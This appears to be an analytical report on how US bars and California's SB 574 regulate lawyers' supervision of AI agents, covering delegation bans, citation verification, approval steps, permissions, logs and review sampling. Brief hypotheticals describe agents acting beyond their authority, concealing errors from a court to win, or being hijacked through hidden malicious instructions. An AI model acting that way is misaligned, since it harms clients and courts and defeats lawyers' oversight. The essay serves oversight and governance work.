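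A human worker may do almost everything that Oregon's hypothetical agents do, including handling the engagement letter. But the worker has been trained, knows that the firm has not yet decided to take the case, and can tell when a question about the form has become a request for advice. An agent whose goal is to sign up a client may have no comparable reason to stop. In Oregon, a lawyer-client relationship depends on the client's reasonable belief that one exists, so the letter could create the relationship and all its duties before any lawyer has heard of the client.

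The Oregon State Bar recommends closer oversight of a chatbot than the ABA requires for a human assistant. It says a responsible lawyer should be notified automatically of conversations that may have created a lawyer-client relationship and review them promptly. Lawyers should also interview each prospective client before going ahead, partly because a chatbot may not recognize that someone is too distressed to decide soundly whether to hire a lawyer. The firm should quickly add the information the chatbot gathers to its conflict system, since a person who never becomes a client may still have disclosed enough to disqualify the firm from acting for the other side.

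The Florida Bar applied almost the same limits to chatbots as to human interviewers. A human must disclose that they are not a lawyer, keep to factual questions and refer legal ones to the lawyer, and a chatbot must identify itself as an AI program. These limits assume that the interviewer can tell a factual question from a legal one. A firm cannot take that for granted with a chatbot, but it can test for it before putting the chatbot on its website.

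A footnote in the Oregon opinion complicates the idea that the agent is simply another assistant. The bar says that staff with appropriate training may take over the review of the chatbot's conversations, so a paralegal can oversee the agent while a lawyer oversees the paralegal. This is easy to explain if the agent is equipment that the paralegal operates. It is harder to explain if both are nonlawyer assistants, because the bar trusts the paralegal to check the agent but presumably would not allow the agent to check the paralegal.

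The Oregon bar words its most important precaution for agents more tentatively than its others, saying that it "would be prudent" to make a chatbot's autonomous actions subject to a lawyer's approval. It does not say that Rule 5.3 requires this. A firm that lets its agent send engagement letters without approval has ignored good advice, but a disciplinary authority would still have to decide whether the firm failed to make reasonable efforts.

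## The view that some work must stay with the lawyer

If a binding rule barred agents from sending an engagement letter without a lawyer's approval, a disciplinary authority would not have to decide whether the firm in the case of the unapproved letter had made reasonable efforts. California has started to write limits of this kind, first in guidance from its State Bar and then in a statute, SB 574, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. *California bill explicitly regulates attorneys’ generative AI use* (Carolino, 2026) reports that the law firm Holland & Knight counts California among the first states to regulate lawyers' use of generative AI explicitly.

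Supporters of fixed limits accept the duties of competence and supervision, but they also hold that some legal work should not be given to a machine at all, however carefully the lawyer set it up.

### Why set a fixed limit

One argument is that a law license certifies a particular person's judgment. The state examines that person before letting them advise clients, and it can take the license away. On this view, a client who pays for a lawyer and gets an agent's unexamined decision has not received that judgment, even if the decision is good. The State Bar of California takes this position in its 2026 guidance. Its ethics committee says that competence requires "more than the mere detection" of false output, and that the lawyer, not the technology, must keep control of strategy and make the final judgments. The committee's advice on fees is consistent with this argument, since lawyers who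 bill by the hour may charge for time spent writing prompts and reviewing output, but not for the hours that AI saved them.

The other argument is that a standard of reasonable care tempts lawyers to check too little. It lets them decide how much checking is enough, often just before a deadline and after the tool has been right many times in a row. A rule that the lawyer must check every citation leaves less room to justify skipping some, and a judge can simply ask whether the lawyer complied.

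California legislators had many examples of AI output that went unchecked. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 574* (2026), cites a researcher's count of 1,641 legal decisions involving AI-fabricated content and a California brief in which ChatGPT had made up 21 of the 23 quotations. These cases show that existing duties did not stop lawyers from filing false citations. They are weaker evidence that a stricter rule would stop them, because citing a nonexistent case in a filing already broke the rules.

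The committee also argued that AI systems' tendency to fabricate makes them "unsuited to practice law unsupervised." Its explanation relied heavily on GPT-4, a model from 2023, and an argument from error rates weakens as models improve. The argument from the license does not depend on error rates, so it is a better basis for a permanent limit. But if agents eventually make fewer mistakes than the average lawyer, clients would be paying for a review that adds little accuracy. That would add expense to legal practice, which the committee itself described as "costly, tedious, and slow."

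### What the State Bar's guidance forbids

In an August 2025 letter, the California Supreme Court asked the State Bar to consider guidance specifically on agentic tools. The bar's AI working group watched live demonstrations of agents before it revised the 2023 guidance, according to a staff report to the bar's trustees, *Request for Approval and Publication of Updated 2026 Practical Guidance* (Mohebbi and Brewer, 2026). The trustees approved the new version in May 2026.

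Most of its limits apply only when "meaningful lawyer supervision and review" is missing. In that case, a lawyer must not let an agent decide substantive legal questions, give legal advice, prepare and file pleadings, or otherwise act as a client's representative. An agent may therefore prepare discovery responses, one of the committee's examples of agentic work, as long as a lawyer supervises and reviews them. The committee does not define "meaningful," but it says that lawyers remain responsible for reviewing and approving all outputs, decisions, advice and filings.

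The limits are stricter for work involving courts. No document may go to a court without a lawyer's review and approval, and lawyers must not let an AI system file documents autonomously, communicate with the court or make representations on their behalf. If a lawyer asked an agent to get a deadline extended, the agent could find the scheduling order, calculate the date and draft the motion, but it would then have to wait until the lawyer had reviewed and approved the draft. Because the restriction is on filing "autonomously", the agent could probably upload the motion after that. A standing instruction to file all routine extension motions would not be enough, because the lawyer would not have reviewed each document.

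For everything else, the committee requires more oversight the more autonomy a system has. A lawyer can review a chatbot's draft when it arrives, but an agent may already have chosen the sources, ordered the issues and left some out before the lawyer sees its work. The committee therefore warns that automated processes may shape strategic decisions that belong to the lawyer. It also expects lawyers to reassess a system whenever they give it a new kind of task, and periodically, because updates can change how it behaves. A junior lawyer must exercise independent judgment about such use and cannot use an agent in a way that breaks the rules, even if a supervisor says to.

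The guidance is advisory, so its "must not" on autonomous filing is the committee's reading of duties lawyers already have. Mohebbi and Brewer likewise describe the guidance and the related rule proposals as reminders of existing obligations. If an agent filed a flawless motion that no lawyer had read, the bar would need to base any discipline on a binding rule, such as the duty of competence.

### What SB 574 requires

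Senator Thomas Umberg's bill passed its final votes on August 31, 2026, by 75 to 0 in the Assembly and 39 to 0 in the Senate, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 30. GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026) reproduces the enacted text. Apart from a clause on confidential information, it places these duties on lawyers:

- "An attorney shall not delegate the practice of law to generative artificial intelligence."
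- A lawyer who uses generative AI to assist in the practice of law must take reasonable steps to verify the accuracy of its output, including all case and statutory citations, and to correct errors in any material the lawyer uses.
- The lawyer must disclose the use of generative AI to the court "for all documents submitted to the court."
- A paper filed in court may not contain any citation that a lawyer responsible for submitting it "has not personally verified."

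The legislature wrote no separate provisions for agents, but it defined generative AI as a system that *can* generate synthetic content such as text. An agent built on a language model therefore falls within the definition even when its only task is to choose and send a file.

The citation duty is the strictest of the four. It covers every citation, whether a person or a program supplied it, and a lawyer who files accurate citations without checking them still violates it. Daily Journal's *California AI rules for lawyers and arbitrators pass Senate, head to Assembly* said that an earlier version made verification "nondelegable no matter who (or what) drafted the filing." One responsible lawyer can apparently check the citations for a whole team, but that lawyer cannot leave the check to a paralegal or a second AI system.

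How a lawyer must verify a citation is less certain. CalMatters' *SB 574* (2026), which collects the official digests of the bill's successive versions, shows that the bill once required a lawyer to have "personally read and verified" each citation, and that legislators later dropped "read and." A lawyer who confirms in a database that a case exists, without reading the opinion, might therefore satisfy the citation rule. But if the brief misdescribed the case, the lawyer could still have failed to take reasonable steps to verify the output.

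The citation rule also has some gaps. Its wording covers any paper filed in any court, but it is part of section 128.7 of the Code of Civil Procedure, which excludes discovery motions, so it apparently does not cover a motion to make an opponent hand over documents. Section 128.7 also gives a lawyer 21 days to withdraw or correct a challenged paper before the court imposes a sanction, so a lawyer who skipped the check can often avoid a sanction under this section by fixing the citations after someone else finds the problem. SB 574 adds no penalty of its own for lawyers. Reed Smith's *California Senate Bill 574 proposes AI regulations for attorneys, arbitrators* (2026), a law firm's note on an early version, predicted enforcement through court sanctions and State Bar discipline, and the enacted text does not change that.

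Wayne Stacy of the Berkeley Center for Law and Technology called the bill largely "duplicative" of existing ethics rules. Holland & Hart's *Do Lawyers Need an AI Law?*, which reports the remark, replies that court rules and ethics opinions are a patchwork that lacks a statute's uniformity and enforceability. Stacy's criticism fits the bill's duty to take reasonable steps, which a competent lawyer already had. It fits its other duties less well, because existing rules did not require every California lawyer to disclose AI use in every court document, and a duty of reasonable care does not forbid delegation.

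### When an agent drafts and a lawyer approves

The ban on delegation is the most far-reaching part of the statute and the least explained. It was a late addition, since the June 22 text banned delegation by arbitrators but not by lawyers. The Assembly committee's July 1 analysis does not discuss a ban for lawyers either, so it offers little help in determining what the legislature meant by "delegate."

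On the broadest reading of SB 574's ban on delegating the practice of law to AI, a paralegal could write a first draft for a lawyer to review, but an AI agent could not. Fraser (2026), a lawyer in private practice, took this reading seriously in *California SB 574* before the bill passed, and the clause became law unchanged. Fraser notes that the legislature defined neither "delegate" nor "the practice of law," a term California courts have struggled with for a century. In *People v. Merchants Protective Corp.* (1922), the court quoted with approval a definition that included legal advice and the preparation of legal instruments and contracts. A later decision held that software's customized suggestions for completing court forms went beyond clerical help and amounted to practicing law. If choosing and completing a form is the practice of law, then drafting a motion surely is, and Fraser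 notes that SB 574 bans delegating such work instead of requiring lawyers to supervise it.

The rest of the statute makes that reading hard to accept. The same section requires lawyers who use generative AI "to assist in the practice of law" to verify the citations in its output and to tell the court when they have used it for a document. Those duties would rarely apply if lawyers could not use AI for research or drafting. The legislature also barred arbitrators from delegating "any part of their decisionmaking process," but did not include "any part" in the ban on lawyers.

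The governor's office also read the ban narrowly. Its press release, *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026), describes it as a ban on "fully handing over" a lawyer's central tasks to AI, such as writing briefs and exercising legal judgment. A press release does not bind a court, but "fully" fits the structure of the statute. An agent that drafts a motion for a lawyer to read, correct and approve is most likely assisting the lawyer, which the statute allows.

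That leaves open what counts as approval. In *Supplemental Public Comment on COPRAC's June 2026 Modified AI Rule Proposals*, Morris (2026), a lawyer writing in an individual capacity, asked the State Bar to answer this question in a comment to its competence rule. Morris proposed that using technology should not count as delegation if the lawyer exercises independent judgment over "material legal decisions" and reviews and approves important work, recommendations and actions before anyone acts on them.

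Under Morris's test, reading the final document is sometimes not enough. Suppose an agent preparing a complaint considers five possible claims, drops two as weak and drafts the other three. The lawyer reads the draft closely, finds every sentence accurate and approves it without learning about the other two. The agent has then made the material legal decision to drop them. The lawyer could avoid this by choosing the claims before the agent starts drafting, or by requiring the agent to list those it rejected. A chatbot raises the same problem on a smaller scale, but an agent can make many such choices before the lawyer sees anything.

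A lawyer can also approve work without exercising any judgment, for example by clicking through forty letters in ten minutes. The record would show an approval for each letter, and a disciplinary authority would have to infer from the timing that nobody had read them. Even a flat ban on delegation therefore leaves open how much thought an approval requires.

Fraser also raises a constitutional doubt. Because the state's highest court sets the conduct rules for lawyers, it is unclear how far the legislature may regulate lawyers' use of AI. A lawyer accused of illegal delegation would have reason to raise this issue.

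### How the State Bar narrowed its duty to verify

While the legislature worked on SB 574, the State Bar was drafting its own changes to the comments on six conduct rules. Its first proposal for Rule 1.1, the competence rule, came close to requiring lawyers to check everything. Under the March 2026 text, as LawNext (2026) reported it, a lawyer using technology "must independently review, verify, and exercise professional judgment regarding any output" used in representing a client. The text covered other technology as well as AI, and LawNext noted that it made no exception for routine tasks or low-stakes matters. If an agent had summarized 300 documents for a case, the lawyer would have had to verify all 300 summaries before using them.

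The ethics committee approved a different text on June 12, after the first round of public comments. Under this text, competence would require a lawyer to "exercise professional judgment over all aspects of that use," including the inputs and outputs. The text now uses "verify" only for legal authorities. A lawyer who cites one to a client or another party must verify that it exists and is accurate. For citations to a court, the comment refers to the duty of candor.

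Bloomberg Law's *California Bar Revises AI Ethics Proposals After Public Feedback* (2026) described the revision as broadening the competence requirements. The revision does cover more subject matter, because "all aspects" includes what a lawyer gives an agent as well as what the agent returns. But the required action is less demanding, since a lawyer can exercise judgment about a summary by deciding that it needs only a spot check. That decision would have violated the March text.

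The State Bar of California attributes the changes to public comments but does not say which objections persuaded it. The most likely one is that nobody could independently verify every output of every technology a law office uses. Morris's submission is only indirect evidence for this, since it dates from the second round of comments. Morris rejects both "verify every word" and "review only the final output" as standards for all situations, and criticizes the June text because a literal duty to exercise judgment over "all aspects" could include hidden computations that no lawyer can inspect. Morris would limit the duty to material aspects and base the amount of review on the risk.

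The second comment period closed on August 6, 2026. The State Bar's trustees must still consider the amendments, and the California Supreme Court must adopt them. Neither step appears to have been announced by early December. Until the court adopts the amendments, lawyers have the enacted SB 574 and the advisory guidance, but no final wording for the comments.

The proposed comments to Rules 5.1 and 5.3, on firms' AI policies and on instructing nonlawyer assistants, went through the first round unchanged. Morris objects that these comments regulate the people who use AI systems without describing controls for a system that acts across a whole workflow. The court had asked specifically about agents, yet the State Bar put its direct limits on them in the advisory guidance rather than in the rule comments.

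### Why candor stays with the lawyer

The case for a fixed limit on delegation is easiest to make under Rule 3.3, the duty of candor to courts. A judge cannot check every case and factual claim in a motion, so the judge relies partly on the assurance of a lawyer who can lose their license for lying. An AI agent can write the same motion, but it has no license to lose, so its assurance gives the judge much less reason to rely on what the motion says.

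Candor can also conflict with the task a lawyer gives an agent. A lawyer who discovers that a motion misstated the evidence may have to tell the court, even if the client then loses the motion. An agent might detect the error, but if its goal is to win the motion, the lawyer has little reason to trust it with the decision to disclose. The State Bar says in its guidance that candor "cannot be delegated to AI." The lawyer remains personally responsible for the truth and legal sufficiency of every submission, and must correct misleading statements to the court even if no one was directing the AI when it produced them.

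Much of the candor rule depends on what the lawyer knows, and a lawyer who files an agent's brief unread may not know about its errors. According to LawNext, California's Rule 3.3 already forbids *knowingly* misquoting authority or citing overruled decisions. The State Bar's proposed comment would address this by saying that candor includes an obligation to verify that cited authorities exist and are accurate, and that none is "fabricated, misstated, or taken out of context." The lawyer could reply that a comment cannot turn a ban on knowing falsehood into a duty to investigate.

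SB 574 avoids that argument for citations, because its verification rule does not depend on what the lawyer knew. Since that rule covers only citations, it helps less with Murray's example of an agent that invents a fact to support a routine extension motion. In that case, a court could rely on the duty to take reasonable steps to verify AI output, or on the older rule that a lawyer who files a paper certifies, after reasonable inquiry, that its factual claims have or are likely to have evidentiary support.

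### Does checking use up the time saved?

The practical objection to this view is that an agent saves time by working without a person. If a lawyer must read every case, check every fact against the record and reconstruct the agent's choices, much of that saving disappears. Clients with small claims would lose the most, because a few extra hours of a lawyer's time can cost more than the claim is worth.

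One reply is that checking an answer often takes less work than finding it. A lawyer who receives a motion citing twelve cases has to look up those twelve, but might have had to read many more to find them. Another is that the rules do not require equally close review of everything. SB 574 requires personal verification only for citations in court papers, and reasonable steps for other output. Morris suggests factors for deciding how much review is reasonable, including the task's importance, the system's autonomy, how easily the lawyer can trace its sources, whether the result will leave the firm, and whether anyone can undo it. Under this approach, correcting the format of an internal memo would need very little review, and an email to opposing counsel would need much more.

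These replies work well for a short motion but less well for large document reviews. The Assembly committee warned that even when people screen out AI's false positives, the system can miss key information that a traditional review would have found. If an agent selects 200 relevant emails out of 50,000, a lawyer can read the 200 fairly quickly and still not know what is in the other 49,800. Finding omissions means sampling the rejected emails or repeating part of the search, so the work of checking depends heavily on the kind of error the lawyer is looking for.

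Proportionate review also restores some of the discretion that fixed limits were meant to remove, because the lawyer again decides how much checking is enough. California's firmest rules apply to citations and court filings, where the lawyer has a definite item to check and a clear moment to stop. When an agent decides to leave out a claim or an email, the lawyer has neither and still has to rely on reasonable steps and professional judgment.

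## The view that agents need their own controls and rules

A lawyer cannot take back an email that an agent has already sent. Some lawyers, bar groups and software companies therefore argue that the important part of supervising an agent happens before it starts, when someone decides what it can do. Several of them also want bars to write rules or guidance specifically for agents.

*From Human-in-the-Loop to Human-at-the-Helm* (National Law Review, 2026), by the legal software company Filevine, compares an agent to a foreman who must pour a foundation by Friday. The foreman learns that the concrete truck cannot come until Monday and hires a new crew at a 50 percent premium without asking anyone. The instructions were sound, but nobody had limited what the foreman could do to carry them out. Filevine has a commercial interest in this argument, and the article overstates the law when it calls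 the duty to supervise "absolute," since Rule 5.3 requires reasonable efforts.

### Where duties written for staff fit badly

Rule 5.3 works best when the supervisor can keep up with the assistant. A paralegal might prepare a few extension requests in a day, and the lawyer can review the first before the paralegal starts the second. Filevine says an agent can take a dozen consequential actions, such as sending emails and changing records, between status calls.

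A firm can also run the same agent on sixty cases at once. Sixty paralegals would make different mistakes, but an agent that misunderstands how a court counts holidays may get the deadline wrong in every case before that court. A lawyer who finds the error once knows where to look for the rest, but this helps much less if the agent has already written to opposing counsel in all sixty cases.

A Colorado Bar Association task force identified another difference in its report, which appears in the Colorado Supreme Court's *Agenda* (2026) for a July meeting of the court's committee on conduct rules. When an intruder breaks into ordinary software, the main danger is that confidential information gets out. An intruder who takes over an agent can also act with the firm's "apparent authority," because the agent's messages come from the firm's own accounts and look legitimate to clients, courts and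 opponents. The task force was concerned about the combination of broad permissions, limited supervision and weak safeguards, not about agents as such.

### Which step must the lawyer check?

In the July column *California's proposed AI ethics rules have a blind spot for agentic AI*, Stephens (2026) argued that the State Bar of California's draft comments would not work for agents. Joe Stephens works for Steno, which sells tools and services to litigators. The column quotes the March wording of the competence comment, which the bar's ethics committee had replaced on June 12.

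Under the March wording, a lawyer had to verify "any output" used in representing a client. Stephens imagines a lawyer who tells an agent to find gaps in an opponent's brief, research counterarguments on jurisdiction and draft a response. If "output" means only the finished draft, the lawyer may miss errors in steps that never appear in it. If it means every step, the lawyer has to redo the work, which leaves little reason to use the agent.

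Stephens is inconsistent about which reading the text supports, first saying that "output" most naturally means the final product, and later that the rule seems to require an audit of every step. One outcome Stephens describes is an exception for agents, under which lawyers would only have to verify the final output thoroughly. That would give lawyers a clear answer, but it would adopt the reading that Stephens had just said might be too thin to protect clients. Neither reading solves the problem, which is a reason to look for controls that operate while the agent is working.

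The June wording removes part of the objection, but its duty to exercise judgment over "all aspects" of the technology's use could still include the intermediate steps. Stephens also points out that the proposed rule changes never mention agentic AI. The State Bar of California had addressed agents in its advisory guidance in May, warning that they increase the risk of lawyers relying on automated work "without contemporaneous review."

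Stephens also asks who supervises an agent that runs overnight. The most natural answer is the lawyer who started it. The answer is less clear if a partner chose the settings, an associate started the run and a technician changed a permission that afternoon, but a firm can deal with this by naming one responsible lawyer for each run.

It is harder to say what that lawyer should do. Nobody watches the agent overnight, and a lawyer who reads a log of 400 actions in the morning can only find out what has already happened. Firms have long sent work to overseas contractors overnight, but a contractor who finds something odd will usually wait and ask. A firm should not assume that an agent will do the same unless someone has tested it or made it stop at that point. Supervision of an overnight run therefore consists almost entirely of what the lawyer arranges the evening before.

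Stephens worries that firms will avoid agents if the bar holds the deploying partner strictly liable for every decision the software makes. California's supervision rules do not impose that kind of liability. Stephens also predicts that firms with offices in several states will configure their AI to follow California's rules in every state, and that some lawyers will ignore rules they find unworkable. Both predictions are plausible, but the column offers no evidence for either.

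### Five controls, applied to a motion for more time

The Colorado task force recommends limited access, human approval, logging and monitoring for highly autonomous systems. Caps on spending or volume, and a way to stop the agent and reverse its work, would complete a fairly standard set of controls. An agent that handles motions to extend deadlines is a useful test of these controls, because the task is routine but a mistake can lose a case. The agent handles every step from finding the scheduling order to filing the papers, and it updates the firm's calendar.

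Limited permissions determine which files, accounts and functions the agent can use. This agent needs to read the docket and orders in its assigned case and save documents to a drafts folder. If it can open nothing else, it cannot attach a client's medical file to an email, even if it guesses wrong or an incoming message contains a hidden malicious instruction. Permissions do not prevent mistakes within its assigned work, such as relying on a scheduling order that it is allowed to open but that the judge has since replaced.

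Permissions are also harder to set when one agent can assign tasks to others. Robert (2026), in *Florida Bar takes aim at agentic AI in new proposed guidelines*, quotes a proposed Florida Bar opinion about an agent that manages a lawyer's calendar. That agent could assign other agents to read the lawyer's emails, record and transcribe meetings, notify invitees and propose agendas, and each task has its own risks. A lawyer who thinks of them all as "the calendar" may give every agent access that only one needs.

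Some lawyers would rather restrict agents less and instruct them better. The law firm Akerman (2025) republished the article that proposed the ten "commandments" for legal agents, which the Alabama State Bar later reprinted. The article argues that denying agents access to information or tasks would waste their potential, and that they should have "free range" under built-in ethical principles. Yet its fifth commandment also limits access, by instructing an agent not to open nonpublic information unless the lawyer expressly directs it to. An agent might disobey that instruction and open a file, which it could not do if it lacked the credentials. The article concedes that current technology cannot guarantee obedience to the commandments, and it calls for monitoring, independent audits and an immediate pause when a system fails to meet the standards. Given that concession, the commandments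 could be a useful addition to permissions but hardly seem a substitute for them.

Approval before irreversible acts means that the agent prepares a step and then waits for a person to approve it. In the National Law Review article, Filevine proposes that no agent email a client, opposing counsel or the court without a "human release click." The extension agent would stop twice, before writing to opposing counsel and before filing. The first stop matters because opposing counsel might agree to the extension only in return for two extra weeks for their own expert report, and an agent whose goal is to get the extension might accept. Filevine notes that the click protects the firm from being bound by statements the agent had no authority to make.

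Requiring a lawyer's approval can cause harm even if the lawyer reads everything before approving it. If the agent finishes the motion at 9 p.m. on the day it is due and the lawyer has gone home, the firm misses the deadline because the agent cannot file without approval. To avoid this, the firm would need to start the agent several days early and send unanswered requests to a second lawyer.

Action logs provide the traceability that Murray calls for, but they do not prevent anything by themselves. Filevine recommends keeping the log of high-stakes tasks in the client's permanent file, so the firm can later prove how the AI reached its conclusion. That works only if the log is accurate and someone can understand it. Monitoring makes logs more useful, because software can alert a lawyer as soon as the agent tries to open a file from another case.

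Caps limit how much an agent can do before a person has to step in. If the firm allows ten outgoing requests a day, the agent that miscounts holidays sends ten wrong dates instead of sixty, and one puzzled reply may be enough to alert the firm. A volume cap doesn't prevent a single disastrous email. It can also block requests when the firm most needs them, such as when a storm closes the courthouse and the firm needs sixty extensions. A spending cap would have stopped Filevine's foreman, but it suits litigation less well because the extension agent spends very little money, and its worst mistake might be the two weeks it gave the other side without getting anything in return.

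The last control is a way to stop the agent and undo its work. Stopping it is technically simple if someone is awake and knows that something is wrong. The firm can undo some steps more fully than others.

| What the agent has done | Can the firm undo it? |
|---|---|
| Drafted the motion | Yes, by deleting the draft |
| Entered a new deadline in the calendar | Yes, if someone notices before the real deadline passes |
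| Emailed opposing counsel | No, although the firm can send a correction |
| Filed the motion | Partly; the firm can withdraw it, but the judge and the other side may have read it |
| Let the deadline pass while waiting for approval | Only if the court agrees to excuse the delay |

The calendar entry may be the most dangerous of these, though it looks the least dangerous. If the agent enters the new deadline as soon as it files the motion, and the lawyer then stops the agent, the calendar shows a date that no judge has granted, and everyone in the firm will rely on it. An effective control is to have the agent change the calendar only after the judge signs the order, which costs nothing and requires no one's approval.

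This example also shows a weakness in sorting tasks by name. Filevine suggests a traffic-light system that lets agents run freely on "green" tasks such as basic scheduling and intake routing. A lawyer checks "yellow" work such as research memos and demand letters, and "red" matters, including final settlement negotiations and court appearances, are closed to autonomous action. Scheduling is green, but a wrong deadline can end a client's case, and the Florida Bar's proposed opinion uses calendar management as its example of how risks multiply. The Colorado task force has a better test, which bases control on how sensitive the information is and how much the system can do without a person. Under that test, a single motion can need loose control at one step and strict control at the next.

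### What the bars have proposed

New York has gone furthest in addressing agents separately. The New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers' Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which the association's House of Delegates approved on October 31, include two guidelines that bear directly on supervision: 9D, "Supervision of Nonlawyers, Vendors, and Automated Systems," and 9E, "Agentic AI and Systems Authorized to Act."

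The titles suggest how the drafters approached the argument over whether an agent is an assistant or a tool. The title of 9D lists automated systems next to nonlawyers rather than as a kind of nonlawyer, so a firm could have a duty to supervise both without anyone settling that argument. The title of 9E singles out systems that someone has *authorized* to act, which directs attention to the firm's decision to grant that authority. This is close to the idea that control should come first. However, the drafters did not write a technical code. Guidelines 9B through 9E all begin on the same page of a 96-page document, so 9E cannot be much longer than a page, while the commentary on supervision takes up about twelve.

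*Guidelines on artificial intelligence issued for lawyers* (Katz, 2026) reports that the association's stated aims include ensuring that "legal decisions are in human hands." The guidelines do not bind New York lawyers or amend the state's conduct rules, according to *NYSBA AI Ethics Guidelines* (Captain Compliance, 2026), a post on a privacy software company's site. A disciplinary authority could still cite 9E as evidence of what careful lawyers do.

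The Florida Bar's proposal relies more on prohibitions. According to Robert, agents should never take depositions, negotiate claims or do anything that calls for a lawyer's own judgment. Lawyers should also tell clients when an AI program is communicating with them and when an agent is recording their conversations with the lawyer. An ethics review committee was due to vote on the proposal in the second week of December 2026, with a final vote by the bar's governors likely in the spring. The ban on depositions is easy to apply, but it is much harder to tell which work calls for judgment. The extension agent, for example, might ask for consent, which is routine, and in the same exchange of emails decide what to offer in return, which is not.

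Colorado is at an earlier stage. Its rules committee's agenda for July 24, 2026 included the task force's recommendations and a report on what other states were doing. The task force addressed its recommendations to the Colorado Bar Association, which would publish guidance, and the section on autonomous systems contains no draft rule. Under a comment to the state's competence rule, which already mentions artificial intelligence, relying on technology does not reduce a lawyer's duty to exercise independent judgment.

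The task force reports that lawyers are building their own agents without their firms' oversight, and that even solo practitioners with no technical background are building them. None of the five controls addresses this problem. A firm cannot limit the permissions of an agent it does not know about. Solo and small firms may gain the most from agents because they have the least staff, but they are also the least able to test them or pay for the safest products. The task force advises them to choose products with strong default protections and avoid any configuration they cannot supervise. For some solo lawyers, that would mean letting an agent draft motions but not send anything.

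Law360's *NYC Bar Committee Calls For Nationwide AI Rules Framework* reported in August 2026 that a New York City Bar Association committee had concluded that AI "cannot substitute for professional legal judgment" and had called for a national framework within the Model Rules. A firm with cases in several states would welcome such a framework, since it may otherwise have to configure one agent for California's statute, New York's guidelines and whatever Florida adopts.

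Amending the Model Rules would be a slow way to create rules for agents. The Colorado Supreme Court papers also include several 2026 ABA proposals to move guidance from its 2011, 2016 and 2018 ethics opinions into the comments to the Model Rules. Each state would still have to decide whether to adopt the amended comments. The shortest gap between an opinion and these proposals is eight years, so at that pace, advice on agents issued in 2026 would reach the comments in 2034 at the earliest.

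### Would "reasonable efforts" be enough?

Supporters of the existing rules reply that those rules already require such controls. The managers' duty in Rule 5.3(a) applies before anything goes wrong. A firm that gave an agent its filing password and access to every client's files, with no approval step, would have great difficulty defending that as reasonable, especially now that bar groups have published lists of the precautions it failed to take.

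This is a good answer to the claim that current duties apply only after the fact. It is less helpful to a lawyer who is setting up an agent and wants to know whether a daily log review is enough. Nonbinding guidance specific to agents can help with that question, and much of what New York and Colorado have produced is nonbinding guidance.

The other part of the reply is that detailed rules go out of date. In 2024 the New York City Bar's ethics committee issued general guidelines on generative AI, explaining that lawyers in developing areas need "guardrails and not hard-and-fast restrictions" (quoted in NY Daily Record, 2024). A little over a year later, *When Ethics Opinions Play Catch-Up*, a critique of the 2024 opinion by the law firm Falcon Rappaport & Berkman, argued that lawyers needed guidance they could act on, particularly because OpenAI had since gone from GPT-4o to GPT-5. Both agreed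 that the technology was changing quickly, but the committee took this as a reason to avoid firm rules, while the firm took it as a reason to be more specific. The New York City Bar's August 2026 paper asks for considerably more than the 2024 guidelines did.

California's experience gives the committee some support. The State Bar's March wording lasted three months, and Stephens's criticism of it was already out of date when it was published.

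Still, some detailed rules would go out of date faster than others. A rule that required firms to keep an agent's "reasoning log" would work only as long as agents produce one that people can read. Requiring a lawyer to approve any message to a court, a client or an opponent before it goes out does not depend on any technology. A bar could have written that rule for paralegals in 1983, though there was less need for it then because a paralegal could not write to sixty opponents in a morning. A short binding rule about acts that a firm cannot undo, with the technical advice left to guidance, would mostly avoid the objection that detailed rules go out of date.

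Rhode Island also separates rules from guidance, but it did not adopt a rule on approval. On June 17, 2026, its supreme court slightly reworded the comment on competence to cover "existing and developing technology." It put the detailed advice in interim guidelines, which do not have the force of law and which it expects to revise. Under the guidelines, managers are to set AI policies and train their staff, but the only agents covered, and only briefly, are chatbots that talk to visitors on a firm's website. The court can easily revise the guidelines, but they will not help a lawyer who runs an agent overnight until it adds advice on that use.

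## Does a lawyer's review catch an agent's errors?

All of these approaches rely on a lawyer to catch the errors in an agent's work. Reasonable efforts usually include review, California's ban on delegation depends on a lawyer's approval, and even an agent with tight permissions waits for someone's approval before acting. If lawyers miss most of the errors, clients have less protection than the rules suggest.

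### How much checking the bars ask for

In Formal Opinion 512, the ABA's ethics committee wrote that the right amount of review depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer may need to check less when using a tool designed for legal practice, or one that performs a discrete task such as generating ideas, particularly if past experience with the tool gives "a reasonable basis for relying on its results." In the committee's example, a lawyer who uses AI to summarize many long contracts would not necessarily have to read every contract after testing the tool on a smaller set and finding those summaries accurate.

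The Mississippi Bar's *Ethics Opinion No. 267* (2024) adopts this passage word for word. It tells lawyers to treat an AI tool as a "virtual assistant" and to "trust but verify," on the grounds that the tool would be pointless if lawyers had to repeat all of its work.

National Law Review's *The American Bar Association and Mississippi Bar Are Giving Lawyers Flawed AI Guidance* (2026) sharply criticizes both bars. In its example, a lawyer has used a legal research tool for some time and never seen it invent a case. Under the ABA's passage, that lawyer may check less, and could then file a fabricated citation. The article also notes that the ABA committee itself called these tools "a rapidly moving target," which makes last month's experience a poor guide to today's product. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a federal appeals court found errors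 in a brief prepared with CoCounsel, a legal-specific tool from Westlaw.

The article's rule is that lawyers should verify output "according to risk," which is closer to the ABA's position than the article's title suggests. The two positions differ mainly on whether a lawyer's good experience with a tool counts as evidence. It does, but it is weaker evidence than most people would guess.

### What a clean sample proves

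Suppose an agent summarizes several thousand leases, and a lawyer checks 60 randomly chosen summaries against their leases and finds no mistakes. If 5 percent of all the summaries were wrong, the chance of drawing 60 correct ones would be 0.95 to the 60th power, or about 4.6 percent. The lawyer can therefore be fairly confident that the error rate is below 5 percent. At the conventional 95 percent confidence level, the exact upper limit is 4.87 percent.

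An agent with a 2 percent error rate would still pass the 60-lease test about 30 percent of the time. After *n* clean checks, the upper limit on the error rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3 divided by *n*. The lawyer would need 299 clean checks to rule out an error rate above 1 percent. A single mistake among the 60 leases would raise the limit from 4.87 to about 7.7 percent.

Whether 49 errors in 1,000 leases is acceptable depends on what the errors are. A misspelled street name does little harm, but a missed clause that lets the landlord cancel when the tenant's company is sold could stop a merger. National Law Review criticizes the ABA's example for not considering how much harm an error could do and not requiring the test set to resemble the rest of the documents.

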